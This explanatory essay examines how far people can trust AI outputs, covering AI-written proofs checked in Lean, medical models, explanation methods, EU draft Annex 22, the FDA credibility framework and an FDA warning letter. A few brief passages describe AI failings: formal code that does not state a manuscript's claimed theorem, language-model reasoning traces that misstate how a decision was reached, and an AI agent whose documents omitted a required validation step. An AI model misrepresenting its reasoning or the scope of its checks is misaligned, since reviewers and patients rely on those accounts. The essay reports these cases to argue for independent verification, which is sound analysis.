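The results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 are less settled. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count another 14 that needed repairs, which they call normal for new mathematics.

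About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. But Xena counts 290 results with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume it did. For many of the other results with code, nobody had yet systematically compared the formal statement with the written one.

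The comparison can take a lot of work. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. That evidence gives weaker assurance than an expert's reading of the definitions.

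The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises people to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as if the author might be trying to mislead them. The strictest check it recommends compares the theorem with a separate statement that the reader trusts, which someone still has to write or read closely. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to put mathematics into languages like Lean but warn that a hasty one could do lasting damage. An unchecked definition could do this, for example, because every later theorem that uses it would inherit any mistake in it.

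### Whether anyone understands the proof

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but the proof that it works assumed a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code proves that form too, so a programmer can now rely on the test without reading any of the code's 17 million lines.

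A mathematician who wants to prove something similar needs to know which ideas make the proof work. Two days after the release, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide traces the hypothesis back to one central inequality, and the inequality back to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright. The kernel had already checked all the steps needed for the hypothesis, but experts still had no complete explanation in ordinary mathematical language.

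On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The theorems are identical to Alpöge's, and all six kernels that Rubinstein ran accepted the compact edition. The rewrite adds little for readers who only need to know whether the hypothesis is true, but those trying to learn from the proof have over 16 million fewer lines to read.

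## Whether a record of reliable predictions is enough

A programmer can rely on a theorem whose proof nobody has fully explained, because the proof checker Lean has verified every step. A hospital that uses a model to read X-rays has a record of how often the model was right instead of such a check. Some philosophers of medicine think a good enough record justifies trusting the model.

### The case for relying on performance

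The argument has three premises:

1. A doctor may trust a process that is known to be right most of the time, even without understanding it.
2. Testing can show that a medical model is such a process.
3. Explanations of a model's individual predictions add little assurance, and some of it is false.

If all three are true, a hospital should choose the model that performs best in tests over a less accurate one it can understand.

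The history of drugs supports the first premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. A doctor who insisted on an explanation would have refused patients lithium. Plausible theories have also harmed patients. The same doctor would have recommended beta-carotene supplements, which researchers expected to help prevent lung cancer, but in a large American trial, people at high risk who took beta-carotene with a form of vitamin A had more lung cancer and more deaths than those who took a placebo.

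In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend the second premise under the name computational reliabilism. On this view, doctors are justified in believing an algorithm's output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability includes comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result is not an artefact of how the model was built, the track record of earlier systems, and experts' judgement.

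Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can replace this evidence. A tool that explains an opaque algorithm is usually opaque too, so doctors who distrust the algorithm have no better reason to trust the tool. But people can test an explanation without needing a second one, which weakens this objection. If a heat map suggests that a model relies on a hospital tag, someone can remove the tag and see whether the output changes. Durán and Jongsma do count transparency as one sign of reliability, though not a sufficient one.

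They also limit their conclusion to belief. Suppose a reliable algorithm reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction, and its reliability alone does not settle who is right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, accept part of the argument but still see reasons for fear, the first being this gap between belief and action. The reason for a prediction can matter when doctors decide whether to treat. If the baby's score rose because a nurse had ordered a blood culture, it gives them no new grounds for treatment.

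The third premise comes from Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, who argued in 2021 that people can use explanations to study a model's general behaviour but not to judge a single prediction. Suppose a heat map is bright over a patient's left lung. The model may have responded to pneumonia, a chest tube or the contrast of the image, and a doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably assume it was pneumonia. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* describes a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding". Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays.

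Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that the objection applies mainly to images. A doctor can interpret an entry in a medical record but not a single pixel. If an explanation shows that a model treated a laboratory result as harmless and the doctor finds it worrying, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust that prediction.

### What a drug trial establishes

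A randomised trial assigns patients at random to get the drug or not, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance, even in ways nobody has measured. If the treated group does better by more than chance can explain, the drug is the reason. The trial therefore measures what happens to patients when doctors use the drug.

A retrospective test score measures how well a model's outputs match the labels in old records. Those outputs didn't affect anyone's care, so a model with a high score could still harm patients when used, as with the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective. To get evidence like that for lithium, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to care with or without the model and compare their outcomes. The randomised study of Epic's sepsis model in Cleveland did this for how quickly patients received antibiotics.

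Even a good trial can miss a fault that affects few patients. Suppose a hospital runs a trial of a risk model with 2,000 patients who have suspected infections. The model treats a missing blood test as a sign of low risk, because doctors in its training data skipped the test when patients looked healthy. At this hospital, the test is missing for patients who arrive at night because the laboratory is closed, so the model can underestimate their risk.

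| Deaths | Usual care | Care guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test available | 90 of 900 | 81 of 900 |
| Blood test missing | 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| All patients | 100 of 1,000 | 106 of 1,000 |

Six extra deaths among 1,000 patients could easily be due to chance, so the researchers would find no clear effect in the trial. They would see the fault only if they analyzed the patients with a missing test separately. Checking every subgroup works less well than knowing which one to check, because with 40 subgroups and the usual 5% threshold, the researchers should expect about two false alarms even if the model makes no difference to anyone.

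Someone who knew how the model handled missing tests could have named the right subgroup before the trial began, or fixed the model first. Cinà and colleagues, who want both trials and explanations, similarly suggest using explanations to reject implausible models early and to decide which patient characteristics to balance between the arms of a trial.

Trial results also tend to stay valid longer for drugs than for models. A drug's effect depends on chemistry and the human body, which stay the same when a hospital buys a new scanner. Antibiotics are an exception, since bacteria evolve. A model's performance can also depend on equipment, record-keeping and doctors' habits, any of which can change within a week.

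Cinà and colleagues add that drugs are only one of medicine's tools. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because controlling some failures requires enough knowledge of the machine. A model that gives different advice for each patient may be more like an X-ray machine than a drug.

### Failures that nobody has sampled

A test can include only the conditions that somebody thought of or happened to collect. Suppose a model makes no errors on *n* randomly chosen cases. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is then below about:

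3 / *n*

If an AI system makes no errors in 3,000 cases, its error rate is probably below one in 1,000. That limit applies only to cases drawn from the same source as the 3,000. It doesn't cover images from a scanner that goes on sale next year, and testing the system on another 3,000 cases from the old scanner wouldn't change that.

It can also be unclear which record applies to a particular patient. The hypothetical scanner-reading model was right for 95% of patients at hospital A, but for none of those whose diagnosis didn't match their scanner type. A patient with early lung disease who walks to the fixed scanner belongs to both groups. Durán and Jongsma recognise that the same system can be more reliable at one hospital than another, but here reliability differs between patients at the same hospital. The hospital can't know that scanner type is the right way to divide them unless it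 knows what the model relies on.

A defender of the reliability argument can answer that hospitals should use a model only in the conditions it was tested in and keep monitoring it. Monitoring works well when errors show up quickly. A weather service learns the next day whether its forecast was right, and can notice within weeks that a model has got worse. But if a model misses a patient's cancer, the patient may not return for a year, and by then the model has read thousands of other scans. The same record of accuracy therefore gives a radiologist less protection than it gives a forecaster.

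Monitoring also can't prevent errors in the first patients after a change. Preventing those errors requires finding the model's weakness in advance, either by reading the model or by using a method that explains it.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shares the doubts about explanations but draws a different conclusion. If an explanation matched a model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, users cannot tell whether their case is among the other 10%. Rudin therefore argues that important decisions should use models that people can read directly.

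An explanation may reproduce a model's outputs but be wrong about how the model works. US courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Race would then help to reproduce the scores without being an input to the program. Outsiders cannot check this by reading the program, because it is secret.

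Rudin reports that a model with three readable rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. The simpler model is also easier to use correctly. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, so if staff mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, which some judges may not realise. A judge could see the same omission at once in a list of three rules.

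Readability can improve accuracy too. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity network, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had been produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models used a small number of meaningful features.

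This evidence comes mainly from tables in which every column has a meaning. If a scoring system for hospital A listed "portable scanner: 3 points", people could see its shortcut before relying on it. But no one can turn TaxiNet's 216,000 pixel values into such a list. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains with images, but says developers can build some forms of readability into image models without losing accuracy.

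Reading a model also does not show which of its rules are wrong. Doctors still had to work out which curves in the readable pneumonia model reflected earlier treatment. A clear rule can even encourage people to mistake a correlation for a cause and try to improve patients' health by changing the wrong thing.

The choice therefore depends on how much less accurate a readable model would be than an opaque one, which a developer can measure. If the difference is small, reliability is no reason to prefer the opaque model, but if it is large, insisting on a readable one means that more patients get a wrong diagnosis. Cinà and colleagues would decide case by case. They think software that speeds up image reconstruction might not need an explanation, while a tool that predicts complications might, if doctors are expected to judge the reasons for its predictions.

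### How well explanation methods find shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would expose a shortcut the auditor did not already suspect. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. In a sound network, this happened less than 10% of the time.

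Heat maps from the faulty networks highlighted the tag, but so did many from the sound ones. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For hand X-rays, four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on faulty networks and 0.46 to 0.61 on sound ones. For dogs, the plain gradient method scored 0.71 on the faulty network and 0.76 on the sound one, so an auditor could have identified the wrong network as faulty. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

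The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warned of possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
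| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more doubtful of the faulty model, but people clearly rejected it only when they had both a warning and the concept test, which measures how much the output depends on a feature that someone has named. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can help confirm a suspicion about a visible shortcut, but are ineffective when nobody suspects one. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure for comparing explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and finds that some of them may be effective.

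Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, offer a reason why heat maps point to shortcuts that a network does not use. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of their dog photographs and 20% of their cat photographs, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. These networks learned the shortcut: their AUROC was 0.92 on similar images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. For comparison, the researchers trained other networks with the watermark on half of each animal's photographs, and others with no watermarks.

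Five attribution methods gave the watermark about twice the importance of an average part of the image in all three groups of networks. If heat maps show what a network has learned, they should have given the watermark far more importance in the first group. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. An ordinary edge-detecting filter, which has no access to the network, produced similar maps.

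One of the methods, with the same settings, had revealed the source tag on Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse pictures. Its heat map may have been bright over the tag only because the tag stood out. The finding still holds because the classifier's output changed when the researchers removed the tag and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car.

Clark and colleagues' result may be a little too harsh. They ignored whether each score pushed the answer towards "cat" or "dog", which could have helped to separate the groups. Even networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when some test images had them, so some of the importance assigned to the watermark was justified. Still, a radiologist should be wary of heat maps, because a metal marker has much sharper edges than early disease. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that maps that agree with a doctor's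 intuition can create an "illusion of interpretability" and hide a fragile model.

A complete account of how a network works would avoid this problem, but researchers have found one difficult to produce. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team was now focusing more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had described their Google DeepMind team's similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

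These results support the third premise for heat maps shown to doctors, but not for ablation and intervention tests, which directly measure whether the output depends on a feature. A hospital with a reliable but opaque model can therefore still ask its supplier to test whether the output changes after moving the marker, hiding the lungs or swapping the scanner type.

### From a model to the world

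For a scientist who wants to learn how nature works, even a reliable model with a faithful explanation is not enough. Oh and Jin write the scientist's reasoning as a chain, in which *f* is the natural process, *h* the model and *g* the explanation:

*f* ← *h* ← *g*

Reliability supports the first link and faithfulness the second, but neither shows that *h* works in the same way as *f*.

Suppose a crystal grows by adding rows, with one atom in the first row, two in the second and so on. After *n* rows it contains:

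1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

Suppose a crystal grows row by row, starting with a single atom, and each row has one more atom than the last. One program counts the atoms by adding up the rows in turn. Another multiplies the number of rows, *n*, by *n* + 1 and halves the result. Both give 5,050 atoms after 100 rows, and both are right for any number of rows. A perfectly faithful explanation of the second program would describe a multiplication, and a scientist who took that for a description of the crystal would be wrong about how it grows. The scientist could discover the mistake by watching a crystal grow, but not by testing the program on more crystals or getting a more detailed explanation of it.

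Oh and Jin argue that if scientists allow only models that share nature's structure, for example by building known causes into the network, that structure comes from the scientists' assumptions and not from the model's success. The assumptions also stop at some level of detail, below which the model can still work differently from nature. Such a model can still teach scientists something. The network that recovered Newton's law of gravity had his laws of motion built in, but not the law of gravity itself. However, its result was only as well supported as the assumptions behind it.

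Oh and Jin distinguish claims about how a phenomenon actually works from claims about how it possibly works. A reliable model and a faithful explanation can suggest how it possibly works, if there is support from outside the model, but they cannot establish how it actually works. As an example, Oh and Jin cite a 2026 analysis of human pancreas sections that used explanations to identify traits of type 2 diabetes. A slice of tissue cannot by itself show whether such a trait causes the disease or results from it. To find out, researchers would have to change the trait in living tissue or follow people from before they become ill.

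In a search for antibiotics published in December 2023, researchers at MIT and the Broad Institute used experiments to test hypotheses drawn from their models. They first measured whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether they harmed human cells. They trained networks on the results and used them to score about 12 million other compounds. For the most promising ones, a search program looked for a part of the molecule that was enough to earn a high score on its own. The team hypothesized that other molecules containing that part would also kill the bacterium.

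The researchers then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Compounds from the groups identified using the networks' features were more likely to work. Those from one group also reduced infections in mice with MRSA, a form of Staphylococcus aureus that resists many antibiotics. If the networks had relied on a quirk of the original measurements, the new compounds would probably have failed.

The networks had identified which part of the molecule to look for, but not how it kills bacteria. The researchers' further experiments on the bacteria indicated that the compounds disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the cell membrane.

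## Medicines manufacturing and drug approval: rules that ask for a model's reasons

Drug regulators have to decide whether a good test score is enough evidence for a company to rely on a model. In July 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of medicines inspectorates from Europe and beyond, issued a six-page draft on AI for comment. The draft, *Annex 22*, proposes that a good test score should not be enough for critical decisions in medicines factories. These factories must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), which covers hygiene, equipment, records and testing.

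The draft covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, meaning they don't keep learning in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs.

### A camera that rejects faulty vials

Suppose a factory fills 100,000 glass vials a day with an injectable medicine. About 100 of them have a fault, such as a crack, a loose stopper or a particle in the liquid. Inspectors check every vial by eye, and the factory wants to replace the inspectors with a camera and a neural network.

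To train the network, engineers photograph 10,000 good vials in blue trays on the filling line. They also photograph 1,000 faulty vials set aside by inspectors, but on a bench, in grey trays and under a brighter lamp. A network that rejects every vial in a grey tray would classify all 11,000 images correctly.

Under the draft, the factory first describes what the network will do and the full range of inputs it will meet, including rare ones. An expert in the manufacturing process takes responsibility for this description. The factory then divides the inputs into subgroups, for example by type of fault, equipment or vial size. Sorting the images by both tray and fault would expose the problem with the trays, because it would show that no faulty vials were in blue trays. But the draft doesn't require the factory to combine characteristics. If the engineers sorted by tray alone, the network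 would score 100% in both groups.

Next, the factory sets the pass marks. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because a network that accepted every vial would be right 99.9% of the time. The draft also suggests sensitivity, which here is the share of faulty vials that the network rejects. The network must do at least as well as the process it replaces, but *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that most organisations have never measured how often their staff make mistakes.

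If the inspectors catch 95% of cracked vials, the network would have to catch 59 out of 59 in a test, or 92 out of 93, to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as good. Six types of fault, two filling lines and three vial sizes make 36 subgroups, so testing each one separately would take at least 2,124 faulty vials. The factory might damage some vials on purpose, but the network could then learn to recognise deliberate damage instead of natural faults.

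The draft also sets rules for the test data. The factory must collect the test images after training or set them aside before training starts, and it must keep them from the developers. It must verify the labels, for instance with several experts or a laboratory test, because a single inspector's labels would include their mistakes. It normally can't use the same vial for training and the final test, which prevents the kind of leakage that occurs when one patient's images are in both sets.

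These precautions would not reveal the model's reliance on the tray if the engineers locked away a random tenth of their 11,000 images for testing, because tray colour would match the labels in those images too. The draft does say test data should represent the intended use, but to apply that rule, someone would have to notice that faulty vials on the real filling line will be in blue trays.

### Reviewing the features

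Annex 22 also calls for evidence beyond the test score. During testing, the system should record which features contributed to each decision, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where they apply. (LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single input.) Before the factory approves the test results, people must review these features to check that the network relies on "relevant and appropriate" ones.

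SHAP gives each feature credit for the average change it makes to the output, over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose the network's score for "faulty" is 0.02 for an intact vial in a blue tray, 0.22 with only a crack, 0.72 with only a grey tray and 0.98 with both. The tray adds 0.70 if it comes first and 0.76 if it comes after the crack, while the crack adds 0.20 or 0.26:

tray = (0.70 + 0.76) / 2 = 0.73

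crack = (0.20 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.23

A reviewer who saw that the tray counted three times as much as the crack should refuse to approve the network, even if it had passed every numerical test. The engineers could then photograph good and faulty vials in both kinds of tray and retrain the network on the photographs.

This requirement is firmer than the one in EASA's learning assurance guidance for aircraft, which asks developers to identify and document suitable explanation methods. But the draft annex doesn't specify how much influence an irrelevant feature may have. It also doesn't name a process expert as the reviewer, though such an expert helps describe the intended use, set the pass marks and plan the test.

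A reviewer checking a heat map might miss the effect of the brighter lamp. The lamp changes the whole picture, including the glass, so the map could be brightest on the vial, where the reviewer expects to see cracks. Attribution methods had similar trouble with the blurred backgrounds in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

A shortcut inside the vial would be even harder to spot. Suppose filling leaves tiny bubbles in the medicine that disappear within an hour. Suppose also that the good vials used for training came straight from the filling line, while the faulty ones had stood for hours and had no bubbles. A network that learned to reject vials without bubbles would produce heat maps centred on the liquid, and a reviewer could assume it was detecting particles. On the filling line every vial has bubbles, so the network would accept nearly all the faulty ones.

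An intervention test would catch all three shortcuts. The engineers could photograph the same cracked vial in both trays, under both lamps, and before and after the bubbles clear. The network should reject the vial in every photograph. The draft doesn't require this test, but a factory could run it easily, since moving a vial to another tray is much simpler than imaging a patient at another hospital.

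### Confidence and monitoring

The draft also recommends a confidence threshold, below which the network can label a vial "undecided" so that an inspector can check it. This could help with vials unlike anything in the training data, but not with vials rejected because of the grey tray, since the network's confidence in those rejections would be high.

Once the network is in use, the factory must assess whether to retest it after any change to the network, the equipment or the process, including the objects in front of the camera. A new tray or glass supplier would prompt an assessment. The factory must also monitor the network's performance, and the draft lists a change in lighting as one example of what to look for.

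Suppose the lamp on the filling line grows dim and the network begins to miss half the faulty vials.

| Vials per day | Normal lamp | Dim lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty vials rejected | 95 | 50 |
| Good vials rejected | 999 | 999 |
| All vials rejected | 1,094 | 1,049 |
| Faulty vials accepted | 5 | 50 |

The number of rejected vials falls by only 4%, which could look like ordinary daily variation, while the number of faulty vials accepted rises tenfold. If inspectors rechecked 1,000 accepted vials a day, they would find a faulty one about every two days instead of every 20, so the change could take a week or more to become clear. Measuring the brightness of the images would reveal the problem much sooner. The draft calls for monitoring inputs as well as performance, but the factory has to know which inputs matter, and an intervention test with the lamp could have shown that brightness does.

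### When people approve every output

*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, an article in Pharmaceutical Online by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a real failure at a European drug company. The company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from its approved procedures. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. A periodic review then found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as low or medium risk, although some should have been high.

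The tool was trained on a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It gave lower ratings when familiar words such as "sterile" were missing. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

A feature review at the first site might not have prevented this, because contamination is a serious risk in sterile manufacturing and a reviewer could reasonably have accepted "sterile" as a relevant word. Testing each site separately would have been more useful, and the draft gives geographical site as an example of a subgroup.

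Under the draft, a company may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and it may need someone to check every output. In Bhandari's example, people checked every output, but the error became visible only when they compared several months of ratings.

### Generative models and the status of the draft

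Annex 22 excludes generative AI, including large language models, from critical uses because such models may give different outputs for the same input. Factories may still use them for other work if a qualified person makes sure the output is suitable. Requiring identical outputs makes a model easier to test, but it doesn't ensure that its outputs are based on good reasons, since a network that relies on the tray could make the same mistake every time.

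Drapeau argues that several of the draft's other checks are also hard to apply to a language model. A drug manufacturer that buys a model can't show that its test cases were absent from the training data, and the supplier may change the model without the manufacturer noticing. The model's explanations may misstate how it reached its decisions, as the reasoning traces about missing X-rays did.

Drapeau proposes testing a particular person, system, version and task together. Factories already do something similar for sterile filling, when staff run the whole process with a growth medium in place of the medicine. For a language model, a factory could plant an invented reference in a document and see whether the reviewer notices it. It could test its feature reviewers by showing them heat maps from a network deliberately trained to rely on the tray.

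The consultation closed in October 2025 after about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). An inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is drafting the annex. Industry associations asked the agency to consider allowing generative AI in critical uses, with a robust way to manage the risks. *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that the group's chair, Brendan Cuddy, said the drafters would consider basing the rules on a model's effect on patients and products instead of on whether it is deterministic. Commenters also wanted a section on training data and bias. The draft has two sections on test data but none on training data, where the network in the vial example learned its shortcut.

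EMA held a workshop on generative AI on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page lists the questions it put to experts, such as whether safeguards can reliably catch invented data and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards and human oversight. None of the questions is directly about how to check a generative model's reasons. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) scheduled speakers from industry and professional associations to lead all six topics on the first day. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

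According to Pharmaceutical Online, no final text had appeared by 4 November 2026. In February, EMA expected to publish one by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. The exclusion of generative models could still change.

### The FDA's credibility framework

The amount of evidence the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects about an AI model depends on how the model is used. The FDA set out this approach in a non-binding draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The draft applies when a company uses AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It covers clinical trials and manufacturing but not drug discovery, so it doesn't apply to a chemist who uses AlphaFold 3 to choose compounds.

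The framework has seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role and any other evidence that will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

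The risk in step 3 depends on how much the model contributes compared with other evidence (its influence) and on the consequence of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants a model to choose low-risk participants who can go home. The model's influence is high because it alone makes the choice, and the consequence is high because someone could have the reaction at home, so the overall risk is high.

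The FDA's other example is a camera that checks how full each vial is. The consequence of an error is high, because a wrong volume could lead to a wrong dose. But the factory also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the FDA rates the camera's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for full details of the model's features, data, labels, training and testing, and expects the model to meet stricter standards. For some low-risk models it may ask for very little. If the evidence falls short, the company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test it more thoroughly, introduce safeguards, try a different kind of model, or change or abandon the planned use.

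The batch samples are a useful check because the factory measures their volume directly, without the camera. Sampling works well if a whole batch is underfilled but poorly if only a few vials are. If 20 of 10,000 vials are underfilled and the factory measures 50, it has about a 10% chance of finding any of them. The camera is the only check on the vials outside the sample, so "low" may understate its influence.

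The model in the hospital example could repeat the error of the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective. The company's records come from participants whom staff watched closely. This may not matter if the label is whether a participant had the reaction. But if the label is whether the participant suffered serious harm, the model could give a low risk to people whom staff had rescued. The FDA asks companies to explain how they established their labels, so a reviewer has a chance to notice the problem.

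Unlike Annex 22, the FDA's seven-step framework doesn't specifically call for a review of the features behind a model's outputs. The FDA recognises that it can be hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, so it asks for a detailed account of how the company built the model. It also warns that models can learn features that have little to do with patients' anatomy or condition. But a company could complete all seven steps without an attribution map or an intervention test, unless the FDA requested one.

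The 2025 draft is still the latest version listed in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026) described it as a draft in October 2026. The FDA and EMA jointly published principles for good AI practice in drug development in January 2026 and are working on a shared glossary. Even the term "validation data" can currently cause confusion, because Annex 22 uses it for data that help developers adjust a model during development, which the FDA calls tuning data.

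A model may itself count as a medical device, for example if it is intended to diagnose patients. The FDA refers developers of these products to two guidance documents. Under the first, finalised in December 2024, a developer can describe planned changes to a model and how it will test them, and the FDA can authorise those changes in advance. The second, a January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their use, recommends showing that the data represent the intended patients, reporting results for relevant subgroups and planning how to monitor performance. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from device rules if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

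### A warning letter about AI in manufacturing

The FDA has used its existing manufacturing rules to criticise one company's use of AI. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, concerns a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs, including some labelled for shingles and genital herpes. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes.

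The company told the inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. It had also sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably produces what it should. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company said it had not known validation was required because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

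The FDA treated the company's failure to review AI-written documents as a violation of a long-standing rule on the duties of a quality unit. The company has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI to write such documents, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear them.

That review would work only if the reviewer knew the regulations independently of the AI. Someone who had learned them from the AI could read every document carefully and still not notice that process validation was missing.
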